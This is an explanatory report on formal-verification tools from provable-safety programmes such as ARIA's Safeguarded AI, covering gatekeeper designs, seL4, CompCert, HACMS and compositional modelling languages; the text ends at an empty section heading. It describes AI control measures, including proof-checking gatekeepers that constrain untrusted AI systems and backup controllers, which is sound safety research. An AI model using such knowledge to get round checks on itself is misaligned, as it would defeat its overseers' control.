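# Formal-methods tools from provable-safety programmes such as ARIA's Safeguarded AI

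## What provable-safety programmes set out to build

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a system precisely and proving what it can and cannot do. Chip makers and the developers of some critical software have used them for decades. From about 2023, several research groups proposed applying them to artificial intelligence, so that an AI system would act in the world only after a proof had shown that it would stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The largest public effort of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK Parliament created to fund ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027.

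A full guarantee for a powerful, general-purpose AI system is a distant aim and may never be achieved. To pursue it, the programmes have to build languages for modelling systems and stating requirements, software for building those models, and AI tools that write proofs. They also expect to produce verified software, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification. It is easier to judge from evidence whether these products are worth having without the guarantee than whether the guarantee is possible.

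### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Some are easy to write, such as the example in Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Others are very hard. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the specification for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice would need a detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the chatbot, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

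Once there is a specification, a developer can test whether the system meets it or try to prove that it does. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay as they were during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and then the figure would no longer hold. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test, but it guarantees nothing if an assumption fails.

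Most of the plans described below depend on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Checking a proof is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath system that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They also explain why it helps to split a proof into parts. If a search over n symbols takes 2ⁿ tries, finding two proofs of 20 symbols takes about two million tries in total, while finding one proof of 40 symbols takes about a trillion. A huge and untrustworthy AI system can therefore do the searching, because any wrong proof it produces will fail the check.

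Two kinds of tool do the checking in practice. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, lets people or AI systems write proofs and checks each step. Lean is also a programming language. De Moura (2026) stresses in *Lean* that a small trusted core checks its proofs and that other programs can recheck them independently. A program verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, is more automated. The programmer writes code and a specification, and the tool tries to prove that the code meets the specification. It often needs hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop.

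A certificate, which is a more general idea than a written-out proof, is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies that some property holds. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding them takes trial and error, but anyone who has them can check them with a single multiplication. For physical systems, the standard example is a Lyapunov function, which is roughly a measure of distance from a resting state that shrinks as the system runs. The existence of such a function shows that the system settles down.

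Formal methods still require trust. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold, including the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware, the specification and the assumptions. Formal methods make that list shorter and more explicit. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 restatement of ARIA's plan, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over the search for proofs. People still have to read and judge these parts, which are notoriously easy to get wrong.

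### The framework of guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee about an AI system.

The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, including what is uncertain about it. Without one, a proof can relate only the system's inputs to its outputs, for example by showing that a small change to a picture never changes the label an image classifier gives it. A proof about physical harm also needs a model of what follows from those outputs. The model has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where possibilities can be assigned probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where only the range of possibilities is known. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian, so that the model lists a set of things a person might do and the proof has to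 hold for each of them.

The specification is a statement about what happens in the world model, and the verifier is the procedure for establishing how far the AI system satisfies it. Formally, a policy π is a rule that picks actions based on past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies within a permitted range. Ideally society sets that range, as it sets the acceptable risk from aircraft or nuclear plants.

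Much of the framework's flexibility comes from letting each part vary in strength. The paper's scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated attacks on the system are levels 4 and 5. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. World models range from black-box simulators trained on data to models proved to be faithful abstractions of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything people want, in all contexts. An engineer can mix levels within one system, for example by using a strong model of the sensors and a weak one of the people nearby.

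The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, however strong the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for a specification that covers n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps with a one in ten thousand chance of error at each, the lower bound is about 90%. This is well short of certainty, which is one reason the framework includes monitors that check for signs that the model is failing and a backup system that takes over when they appear.

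An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper answers that a model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. The last answer seems right, but it only supports stating assumptions. It does not show that anyone can state good enough ones for a hospital or a laboratory. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an invitation to be a co-author, pressed this point in a comment on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a list of possible projects. He supports the research as one part of a wider portfolio, but does not believe that any of the proposed approaches guarantees safety, because safety is a property of a whole system, including its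 social surroundings. As an exercise, he asked readers to write a world model and specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate biosecurity research.

### A water tank as an example

A water tank, a much smaller system than a laboratory, shows how the parts fit together. The water level ranges from 0 to 10 and starts at 2. At each step it rises by one with probability 0.25 and otherwise falls by one. The run ends when the tank is empty or the level reaches 10, which counts as overflow.

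Those sentences are the world model. They give the possible states, the starting state and the rule for moving from one state to the next. We can imagine that a controller operates the drain. A fuller model would give the chance of a rise for each drain setting, and the controller's policy would choose the setting. Here the policy is fixed, so the 0.25 already includes its effect.

A usable specification limits the probability of overflow over the whole run to 1 in 1,000. A verifier could not confirm that the tank never overflows, because eight rises in a row would take the level from 2 to 10, and that has a probability of about 1 in 65,000. The limit is a decision about acceptable risk, and mathematics can show whether the tank meets it but not whether it is the right limit.

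The guarantee is a checked proof that, in this model, the probability of overflow does not exceed the limit. Even in a system this small, the level can move back and forth between 2 and 3 or between 5 and 6 for any number of steps, so nobody can list every possible history, and a certificate has to cover them all at once.

Seeing no overflow in 3,000 test runs would support the same limit with roughly 95% confidence. If those runs used the real tank, they would also catch mistakes that the proof cannot. For example, if a worn valve raised the chance of a rise to 0.4, the proof would still be correct about the model but would no longer describe the tank. One remedy is to specify in the model only that the chance of a rise is between 0.2 and 0.3. The verifier must then establish the limit for every value in that range, which is harder but more valuable.

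### ARIA's gatekeeper

Safeguarded AI began as a plan to do this for systems such as electricity grids, with AI doing most of the work. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, calls the central system a gatekeeper. It would let an AI's proposed action or controller through only with a checked safety guarantee. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", is a software engineer and was the programme's first director. His workflow ran roughly as follows:

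1. Experts write the world model and the specification for one application, with help from AI models tuned for the task. People review every change before it enters a shared store, as software teams review code.
2. A training loop turns a strong general AI model into a controller for that application, in a form that lends itself to proof.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below the limit, for every starting condition that the world model allows.
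4. A proof checker, with a proof of its own correctness, accepts or rejects the result. If it accepts, the operators can deploy the controller. A failed attempt can yield a counterexample, which goes back into the training.

The thesis gives a sample specification that compares two versions of the same future, with the same chance events in both. The AI controller acts in the first and does nothing in the second. The probability that someone comes to harm in the first but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000. No power grid could meet a stricter requirement that nobody comes to harm.

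Some controllers may be too complicated to prove safe in advance, so the thesis describes a check during operation. Before each action, the verifier must confirm that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the check made one step earlier ensures that it can recover. The safety proof then has to cover the backup and the switch between controllers, but not the main controller, however opaque it is.

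The ultimate purpose was to get competing developers of advanced AI to agree to use their strongest systems only inside safeguards of this kind. Dalrymple thought they might agree if the guarantees could capture more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and make the world safe enough against rogue AI in less than 15 years. The programme itself aimed only for a working demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

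ARIA divided the work into strands, each meant to refute a different objection. The theory strand was to define a mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs, and the platform strand was to turn that language into software with a store, a proof checker and an interface for experts. Together they were meant to show that safety in the real world can be formally specified. The machine-learning strand was to build the AI models that write world models, search for proofs and train controllers, and to show that provably safe systems could compete on performance. The applications strand was to show that organisations would use the result, and to supply the benchmarks for judging the machine learning.

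ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a first call for proposals, offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to draw up full plans for the machine-learning strand. A single £18 million award to run the strand would follow.

| Planned date | Hand-over |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the platform teams' requirements |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four areas |
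| September 2026 | The theory teams give the platform teams a full definition of the language |
| August to September 2027 | The platform teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance of the code |
| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver products or live pilots |

The schedule would have given the applications teams only three or four months between the release of the finished platform and their deadline for delivering something that worked on it, although early prototypes would have appeared sooner. The machine-learning organisation was to approve the platform's requirements at the start and take over its code at the end. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in 2025 as part of a shift towards securing critical infrastructure.

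Dalrymple had written that success in any one of the three demonstrations (the language and platform, the machine learning, or the applications) would make the programme valuable. The plan partly supports this, because work on theory and the platform was to be open source and free of restrictive patents so that outsiders could use it. But the strands depended on each other, and a language designed for AI proof-searchers is less obviously useful if nobody has trained them.

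### Proof-carrying code and two smaller organisations

In 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argued for a programme that extends proof-carrying code. In proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain rules. Tegmark and Omohundro would add hardware that runs only programs with such a proof. AI may write the code and the proof but must not write the proof checker. A DNA synthesiser would not start, and a drone would not take off, until a secure chip had checked the proof for that action.

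Dalrymple's gatekeeper would certify a neural network or put one behind a certified switch. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of large networks are too messy to verify. They would instead use networks to discover an algorithm, then extract it into ordinary code, which people can prove things about. They argue that a network's great advantage lies in learning, and that it loses this advantage once the learning is over. Whether anyone can extract a large language model's abilities this way is an open research problem. Tegmark and Omohundro see two routes. An AI system could write out its own knowledge as code, though they concede this may take human-level AI, or a second AI could study the first one's trained network and extract the knowledge from outside.

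*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* supports the claim in its title with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there is some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This reasoning establishes less than the title claims, because a proof can exist but be too long for anyone to find, and the theorem applies to a machine's formal description, which the real machine may not match.

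The Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark pursues this programme, still works on the software half. Its core idea, as Helia put it in a recruitment notice, is to deploy verified code written by AI in place of untrusted neural networks. In April 2026 the foundation joined the Signal messaging service and the organisation behind Lean in a project to verify Signal's protocol and code. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) describes a division of labour in which people write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. The foundation's tools also list every gap and unproved assumption in a project, which in effect publishes part of the project's trusted base.

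Atlas Computing, a small non-profit formed in October 2023, described itself as building an ecosystem around Dalrymple's ideas. To stay independent, it took no money from ARIA and chose tools that should be possible without any of ARIA's results. Its main interest is in helping people produce specifications from old code or plain language. By early 2025 it had a grant to prototype such tools, beginning with descriptions of cryptography, according to *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025).

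### Pieces that could be useful alone

Even the strongest advocates of the full guarantee expected useful results short of it. Dalrymple and colleagues call quick partial successes plausible and useful, and mention verified sensors, remote kill switches and limits on where a device will operate. Tegmark and Omohundro list secure logins, privacy protocols and critical infrastructure as well-specified problems worth solving before anyone tries to formalise the survival of humanity. Goldhaber and Omohundro's 14 projects include a library of reusable specifications, and translators between formal languages so that a programmer in Dafny could use theorems proved in Lean.

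Set against the plans above, the candidates for separate use are these:

- languages for modelling systems and stating requirements, which might let specialists combine models from different fields
- certificates and their checkers, which might serve any engineer with a control system to certify
- modelling software, which might help people build and question a model even if they never prove anything about it
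- AI tools that write specifications and proofs, including autoformalization, the translation of informal text or intent into formal definitions, specifications or proofs by machine
- verified software for critical infrastructure, which can remove whole classes of faults whether or not an AI system is involved

Hardware that checks proofs before it acts is also one of these tools in principle, but it is further from use than the others. As a first exercise, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds called this a compact test of the whole approach and predicted that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. He offered to bet up to $10,000 on his doubts.

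Three tests can help separate useful components from those that only might be useful. The first is whether the component works. A published design is weak evidence of this, while a proof that an independent checker accepts, or a trial against the method people already use, is much stronger. The second is whether anyone outside the programme uses it. Adoption by people the programme does not pay counts for more, because teams with a grant to try a tool have reasons to try it that others lack. The third is whether it is useful without the missing pieces. A certificate for the water tank passes easily, since an engineer who trusts the model can use it immediately, without a gatekeeper. A modelling language passes only if people want to read and write models in it for their own reasons.

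The answers can change with time. Goldhaber and Omohundro advised against putting much effort into systems built with the tools of 2024, because they expected that within two years AI would be able to do in an afternoon what took a software team a year. If they were right, a hand-built proof tool could work and find users but soon become obsolete, while a good specification would become more valuable as proofs became easier to produce.

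## Before 2024: what verified software had delivered and what it cost

People had been proving properties of working software, mostly by hand, for more than a decade before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA argues that a project to protect drones and helicopters from hackers showed that verified systems can withstand determined attackers. It also argues that the labour behind an operating-system kernel and a compiler shows why the method was too slow and expensive for general use before AI could help. Both arguments are broadly right, though the labour figures don't all measure the same thing and the attack tests support a narrower claim than they seem to.

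### seL4, a verified kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel from the Australian research centre NICTA. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof of the microkernel's functional correctness, meaning that its C code does only what the specification allows.

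The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, all inside the proof assistant Isabelle:

1. The abstract specification says what each operation does. For scheduling, it says only that the kernel picks some program thread that is ready to run, or else idles.
2. The executable specification says how. It searches a set of queues for the ready thread with the highest priority. The team first wrote this level as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle.
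3. The C code adds pointers and memory layout. The team wrote it by hand for speed and loaded it into Isabelle with a precise model of what C programs mean.

The team then proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that the upper level permits everything the lower level can do. Whenever the C code and the executable specification are in matching states, any step the C code takes leads to a state that matches one the specification could also reach. If the two start in matching states, they therefore continue to match. The same holds between the upper two levels, so further proofs about the kernel can usually use the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the code.

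Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, no reference to a block of memory survives when the kernel reuses the block. The team proved more than 150 invariants by showing that every operation preserves each one. According to the seL4 project's history, the team removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof, on 29 July 2009.

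The 2009 proof implies that no program running on seL4 can make the kernel crash, loop forever or follow a bad pointer. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team later checked the compiled kernel against the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. The team also proved that a suitably configured kernel stops one program from altering or reading another's data without permission, although a program might still learn something from timing.

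Verification also found 144 defects in the C code that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and an adaptation to a second type of processor had turned up 16 others before verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing errors or missing checks, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The later verified version was slightly slower than a comparable unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message rather than 206.

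### CompCert, a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a fault in it can undo a proof about the source code. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy began at the French institute INRIA, compiles a large subset of C. Its main theorem concerns observable behaviour: whether a program stops, runs forever or crashes, and what it reads and writes on the way. Write S ⇓ B if program S has behaviour B. Then Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), proves that

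if the compiler turns S into C, and S ⇓ B, and B is not a crash or other undefined behaviour, then C ⇓ B.

The compiler may fail to compile a program, but it never silently produces wrong code from a sound one. Leroy points out that a compiler that always failed would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that this one is useful.

CompCert compiles programs in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Leroy defined the meaning of each language precisely, proved that each pass preserves behaviour, and combined the proofs to cover the whole sequence. One pass assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers, so that two values needed at the same time never share a register. Leroy used unverified code to search for a good assignment and proved only the checker correct, so the assignment serves as a certificate. The parser, assembler and linker were unverified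 in 2009. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at its second level of optimisation.

### Counting the labour

ARIA says verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, though the labour figure depends on which work is included. The line count matches the 2009 paper, which gives 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, but the proof did not cover all of them. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 7,500 verified lines.

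| What the count covers | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Correctness proof, work specific to seL4 | 11 |
| The same, plus general proof tools and libraries | about 20 |
| The same, plus designing and writing the kernel | about 22 |
| Trustworthy Systems' own total for the kernel and its proof | about 25 |
| Proofs of correctness, a faster message path, security and the compiled code | 27 |
| All the work itemised in 2014, including the kernel | about 31 |

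The figure of 27 person-years does not appear in the 2009 paper. ARIA may have got it by adding four entries in the 2014 accounts (20.5, 0.4, 4.1 and 2). If so, it covers much more than the original proof, and nine of those person-years went into tools that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would need eight person-years for code and proof together, about twice what a standard cost model predicts for writing such a kernel without a proof. They put the cost of the original kernel and correctness proof at $362 a line, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a less demanding security certificate. Their 2009 paper had misprinted the industry figure as $10,000, which made verification look far cheaper by comparison than it was.

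ARIA says CompCert took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof in Rocq (then called Coq), which matches Leroy's *Compiler verification for fun and profit* (2014). But only 54% of those lines were proof scripts, and 15% were the compiler itself. The original CompCert paper reported 42,000 lines and three person-years. By 2011, Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* gave 50,000 lines and four person-years. The counts rose because the compiler grew.

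These totals don't measure the effort of changing verified software. Adding one simple system call to seL4 took a day, and repairing the proof took less than a week. A new way of handling replies between programs affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the proof, and verifying the code again took about a person-year.

### HACMS: verified software under attack

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is its managers' account. The aircraft team worked on a small open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

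DARPA hired a red team of professional penetration testers to attack the vehicles before and after the work. They had six weeks at the start, with the full documentation and source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also broke into the original Little Bird, and by 2013 could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an article by seL4's developers.

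In the first phase, the team replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. The company Galois wrote much of it in Ivory, a restricted language it had designed to rule out memory errors such as writing past the end of an array. The team proved that the whole system is free of memory errors, that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The red team again had six weeks and all the code, but could not break in by radio. Physical access, attacks on the hardware and radio jamming were outside the rules or the guarantees.

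The second phase was more realistic, because engineers can rarely replace all of a vehicle's software. The team gave the quadcopter a second computer that ran an unverified camera application on ordinary Linux. seL4 kept Linux in its own partition, away from the critical code. This time the red team also received administrator access inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

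Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not verification specialists, made similar changes to the helicopter. They first moved its mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. Then they split the software into separate virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and finally rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept to its route and the pilot never touched the controls.

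Much of the software on the helicopter had no proof of correctness:

| Part of the helicopter's software | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | Proofs of correctness and isolation |
| Configuration of the partitions | Proof that access rights match the design; the start-up program has a proof only for a model of it |
| Communications, cryptography and mission management | Written in Ivory, which prevents memory errors but does not ensure correct behaviour |
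| Network component | Ordinary C, including existing library code |
| Camera software and Linux | None; the engineers expected it to have vulnerabilities |
| Outer loops of the flight control | Generated from Ivory |
| Geofence (a monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a set area) and detection of being on the ground | Proof of correctness |

The partition test is the programme's best evidence. The attackers were already inside the machine, with every advantage short of physical access, and a proved boundary held. The test also shows that a proof about a small component can protect a much larger system if the designers arrange the rest of the system around that component.

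The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence for proofs in particular. The original quadcopter had no security at all. The engineers added authentication, a safer language, partitions and proofs, and any of the first three might have stopped the original attack. HACMS compared the new vehicles with the old ones, not with an unverified version of the new design. It also did not prove that the whole aircraft was secure. seL4's developers say that the link between their theorems and the security of the full system remained informal. For example, the rule that only authorised commands reach the flight computer depended on the cryptographic component, which could not corrupt memory but might still have had a logic error. Six weeks without a break-in shows only that this red team did not find a way in.

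### Cryptography in browsers and operating systems

Verified cryptography, unlike the HACMS demonstrations, reached the general public. In 2017 Mozilla added code from HACL*, a verified library by researchers at INRIA and Microsoft, to its Firefox browser. From 2018 Google used code from Fiat Cryptography, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the library that handles encryption for Chrome and Android. Linux developers added code from both projects to the kernel in 2020.

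All three adopted code for Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It uses arithmetic on 255-bit numbers, which do not fit in a 64-bit register, so fast programs typically split each number into five pieces and carry any overflow from one piece to the next. A missed carry may affect so few inputs that random testing would never find one, but an attacker who studied the code might construct one. A proof covers all inputs, and HACL*'s proofs also show that the sequence of instructions and memory accesses does not depend on the secret key, which prevents a common way of leaking the key through timing.

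Fiat Cryptography also made the proofs reusable. Its developers proved a general algorithm correct once, and a tool then specialised it for a particular prime number and type of processor, producing C code with a proof. The result was as fast as code that experts had tuned by hand, so browser makers lost no speed by switching. They could replace a function with its verified equivalent without reading the proof or redesigning the code around it. By contrast, a company that adopts seL4 has to rebuild its system on a new kernel.

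This is the clearest case before 2024 of people adopting verified software without a research programme paying them to do so. It is also a narrow case, because the verification protects only against faults in a few browser functions, and the millions of lines of code around them have no such proof.

### Why the methods stayed with specialists

The successes were small programs that a great deal depended on. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues list an implementation of a standard method for authenticating messages with only 407 lines of code that needed 14,400 lines of proof. At that ratio, a proof is practical only for code that many systems share or that could do serious damage if it failed.

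A precise and stable specification mattered almost as much. Cryptographic standards define the output exactly and seldom change. A compiler's output must behave as its input does, a specification that fits in a sentence. Fisher and colleagues think this is one reason CompCert took so much less work than seL4, whose specification has to describe every service the kernel provides. The other reason they give is that a compiler divides into passes with separate proofs, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. In both projects the developers wrote the code with the proof in mind, which is much easier than verifying existing code.

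Most commercial software has none of these advantages. Its requirements are vague and change often, and a company that waits for a proof may lose its market. Verification also needed rare skills. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide. Andronick (2019), who worked on seL4, says that the kernel's uptake depended on researchers and engineers from several disciplines working as one team, which customers can't easily buy.

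Lighter methods spread more easily. Facebook's Infer tool could automatically check a change to the company's mobile apps in less than ten minutes, and developers had to deal with its findings before the change went in. But it looked only for null-pointer errors and resource leaks, and could not show that an app worked as intended. At Amazon, an engineer won colleagues over to a method for checking designs by calling it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and avoiding the term "formal methods".

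The other obstacle was that companies selling faulty software rarely paid for the damage it caused, so they had little financial reason to pay for proofs. DARPA hoped military buyers would start requiring proofs in their contracts, and that suppliers would then use the same skills for civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

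## 2024 to 2026: languages for modelling systems and stating requirements

seL4 and CompCert are programs, and their developers could describe each of them completely inside one proof assistant. Nobody has a single language of that kind for a power grid or a hospital's drug supply. Engineers describe the physics with differential equations, random failures with Markov processes and the flow of orders with Petri nets, and a proof about the whole system has to cover all of these at once. ARIA's theory strand, which opened in April 2024, set out to design a common language for such models and for the requirements they must meet.

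### What ARIA asked for

Dalrymple's call for theory proposals asked for an exact syntax, so that a computer could store and edit models, and a formal meaning, so that a checker could verify claims about them. The call also listed what the finished language should be able to do:

- express many, if not all, of more than 20 kinds of model, from Petri nets and stochastic differential equations to games with many players and large language models
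- combine models of different kinds, whether as alternative modes of one system, as neighbours that must agree where they meet, or with one model's output setting another's parameters
- represent both chance and ignorance of the chances
- state that one model is an exact simulation, a safe simplification or a close approximation of another
- handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box
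- support version control, so that a small change to one component needs only a small change to the proofs

The last item would spare developers the long repairs to the proof that some small changes to seL4 required.

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and made 22 awards, more than the 10 to 16 it had expected. Each team was to pick one piece that a complete solution might plausibly need. Dalrymple thought part of the difficulty was social, because specialists in one kind of model often don't know the concepts that specialists in another kind use. He therefore asked the teams to meet every quarter and rate each other's helpfulness in confidential surveys. In a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, a lead author would combine the results into a dissertation-length definition of the language.

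### Where existing languages stop

The water tank shows what ignorance of the chances does to a proof. The level starts at 2, and the run ends when it reaches 0 or 10. Suppose the engineers now know only that the chance p of a rise lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.4. The requirement becomes

for every p from 0.25 to 0.4, P(the level eventually reaches 10) ≤ 1/1,000.

If r = (1 − p)/p, the probability of overflow is (r² − 1)/(r¹⁰ − 1). This is 1 in 7,381 when p is 0.25 but about 1 in 45 when p is 0.4, so the tank does not meet the limit. It would do so only if p stayed below about 0.302. The engineers could replace the valve, or they could measure it more carefully and hope to rule out the higher values. They could also assign a probability to each possible value of p and take an average, but without data the result would depend on a guess.

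Older languages each describe part of such a system:

| Language | What it describes well | What its basic form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Water flowing continuously in and out | A controller that switches between modes; chance |
| Markov chain | Random steps with known probabilities | Unknown probabilities; continuous flow |
| Interval Markov chain | Random steps with probabilities in a known range | Continuous flow |
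| Petri net | Items moving through a process, such as repair jobs waiting for a technician | Physics; probabilities |
| Hybrid automaton | Continuous flow with switches between modes | Chance |

Interval Markov chains, available since the early 1990s, can already model the uncertain tank, and extended versions of the other languages fill some gaps too. The argument for something new concerns larger systems, where a controller switches pumps on and off, the pressure varies continuously, the sensors are noisy and nobody has good figures for how often a valve sticks. Combined languages exist for some of these mixtures, but each has its own tools, and a proof in one is of little use in another. Ammann argues that choosing any one of them would limit in advance what the programme could be used for. Her 2026 plan is more modest than creating one language for everybody. It describes a common layer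 in which specialists can define and connect their own languages.

### Systems as boxes with interfaces

ARIA chose category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, in the hope that it would supply the common layer. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining arrows end to end. In one common way of modelling systems, the objects are types of connection, such as a flow of water or a voltage, and the arrows are the systems. Mathematicians draw these systems as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for systems and wires show what passes between them. The diagrams are as exact as equations, because a theorem guarantees that if bending the wires turns one diagram into another without changing any connection, both represent the same system.

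John Baez is a mathematician whose work influenced the programme, though he chose not to take part. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), he writes that the reasoning behind the programme's approach, as he understands it, is that software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Matteo Capucci, who leads one of the theory projects, commented on the post that much of the work combines existing ideas and that the novelty lies mostly in doing it all at once.

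The most developed version comes from Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers of the Topos Institute, a research organisation for applied category theory. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, set out the basic ideas of the field, which amount to a procedure:

1. Describe each system's interface, through which all its contact with the outside takes place. A tank's interface might consist of an inflow and an outflow.
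2. Describe separately how the interfaces connect, for example that one tank's outflow is the next tank's inflow.
3. Apply the connections to the systems. The result is itself a system with an interface, so it can become a part of something larger.
4. Prove which facts about the whole follow from facts about the parts and their connections.

The last step, which involves safety proofs, does not always succeed. Libkind and Myers acknowledge that the parts sometimes determine only some of the whole system's behaviour.

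Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove a result of this kind for machines that move in steps. Such a machine has an output v(s) that depends on its current state s, and an update u(s, i) that gives its next state after an input i. The engineer chooses a set of safe states φ, an assumption α about the inputs and a guarantee γ about the outputs, and then proves two things:

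- if φ(s) and α(i) hold, then φ(u(s, i)) holds
- if φ(s) holds, then γ(v(s)) holds

The machine stays safe as long as its inputs satisfy its assumptions, and while it is safe, its outputs satisfy its guarantees. A separate check of the connections must show that the parts' guarantees, together with the engineer's assumptions about the outside world, imply every part's assumptions. If all the checks succeed, the whole system stays safe.

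Suppose two tanks hold 10 units each, and the upper one drains into the lower one. At every step the upper tank releases 2 units, or everything it holds if that is less, so it can't overflow if rain adds at most 2 units a step. The lower tank releases up to 3 units a step and can't overflow if at most 3 flow in. To check the connection, an engineer only has to confirm that the upper tank's maximum release of 2 units is no more than the 3 the lower tank can safely receive. This avoids checking every combination of levels. With 11 possible levels per tank, two tanks have 121 combinations and ten have about 26 billion. If an engineer later installs an upper tank that releases 4 units a step, the connection check fails, but the proof about the lower tank remains valid. This is the kind of version control the call referred to.

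Capucci and Myers point out that computer scientists have reasoned from assumptions and guarantees for decades. They contribute a single theorem that covers ordinary machines, random processes and systems of differential equations, where it can combine Lyapunov functions. They leave practical implementation to future work. Their example specifications require a system to stay within a set of states, but the random tank always has some chance of overflowing, so its specification needs to limit that probability instead.

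### Comparing models as well as joining them

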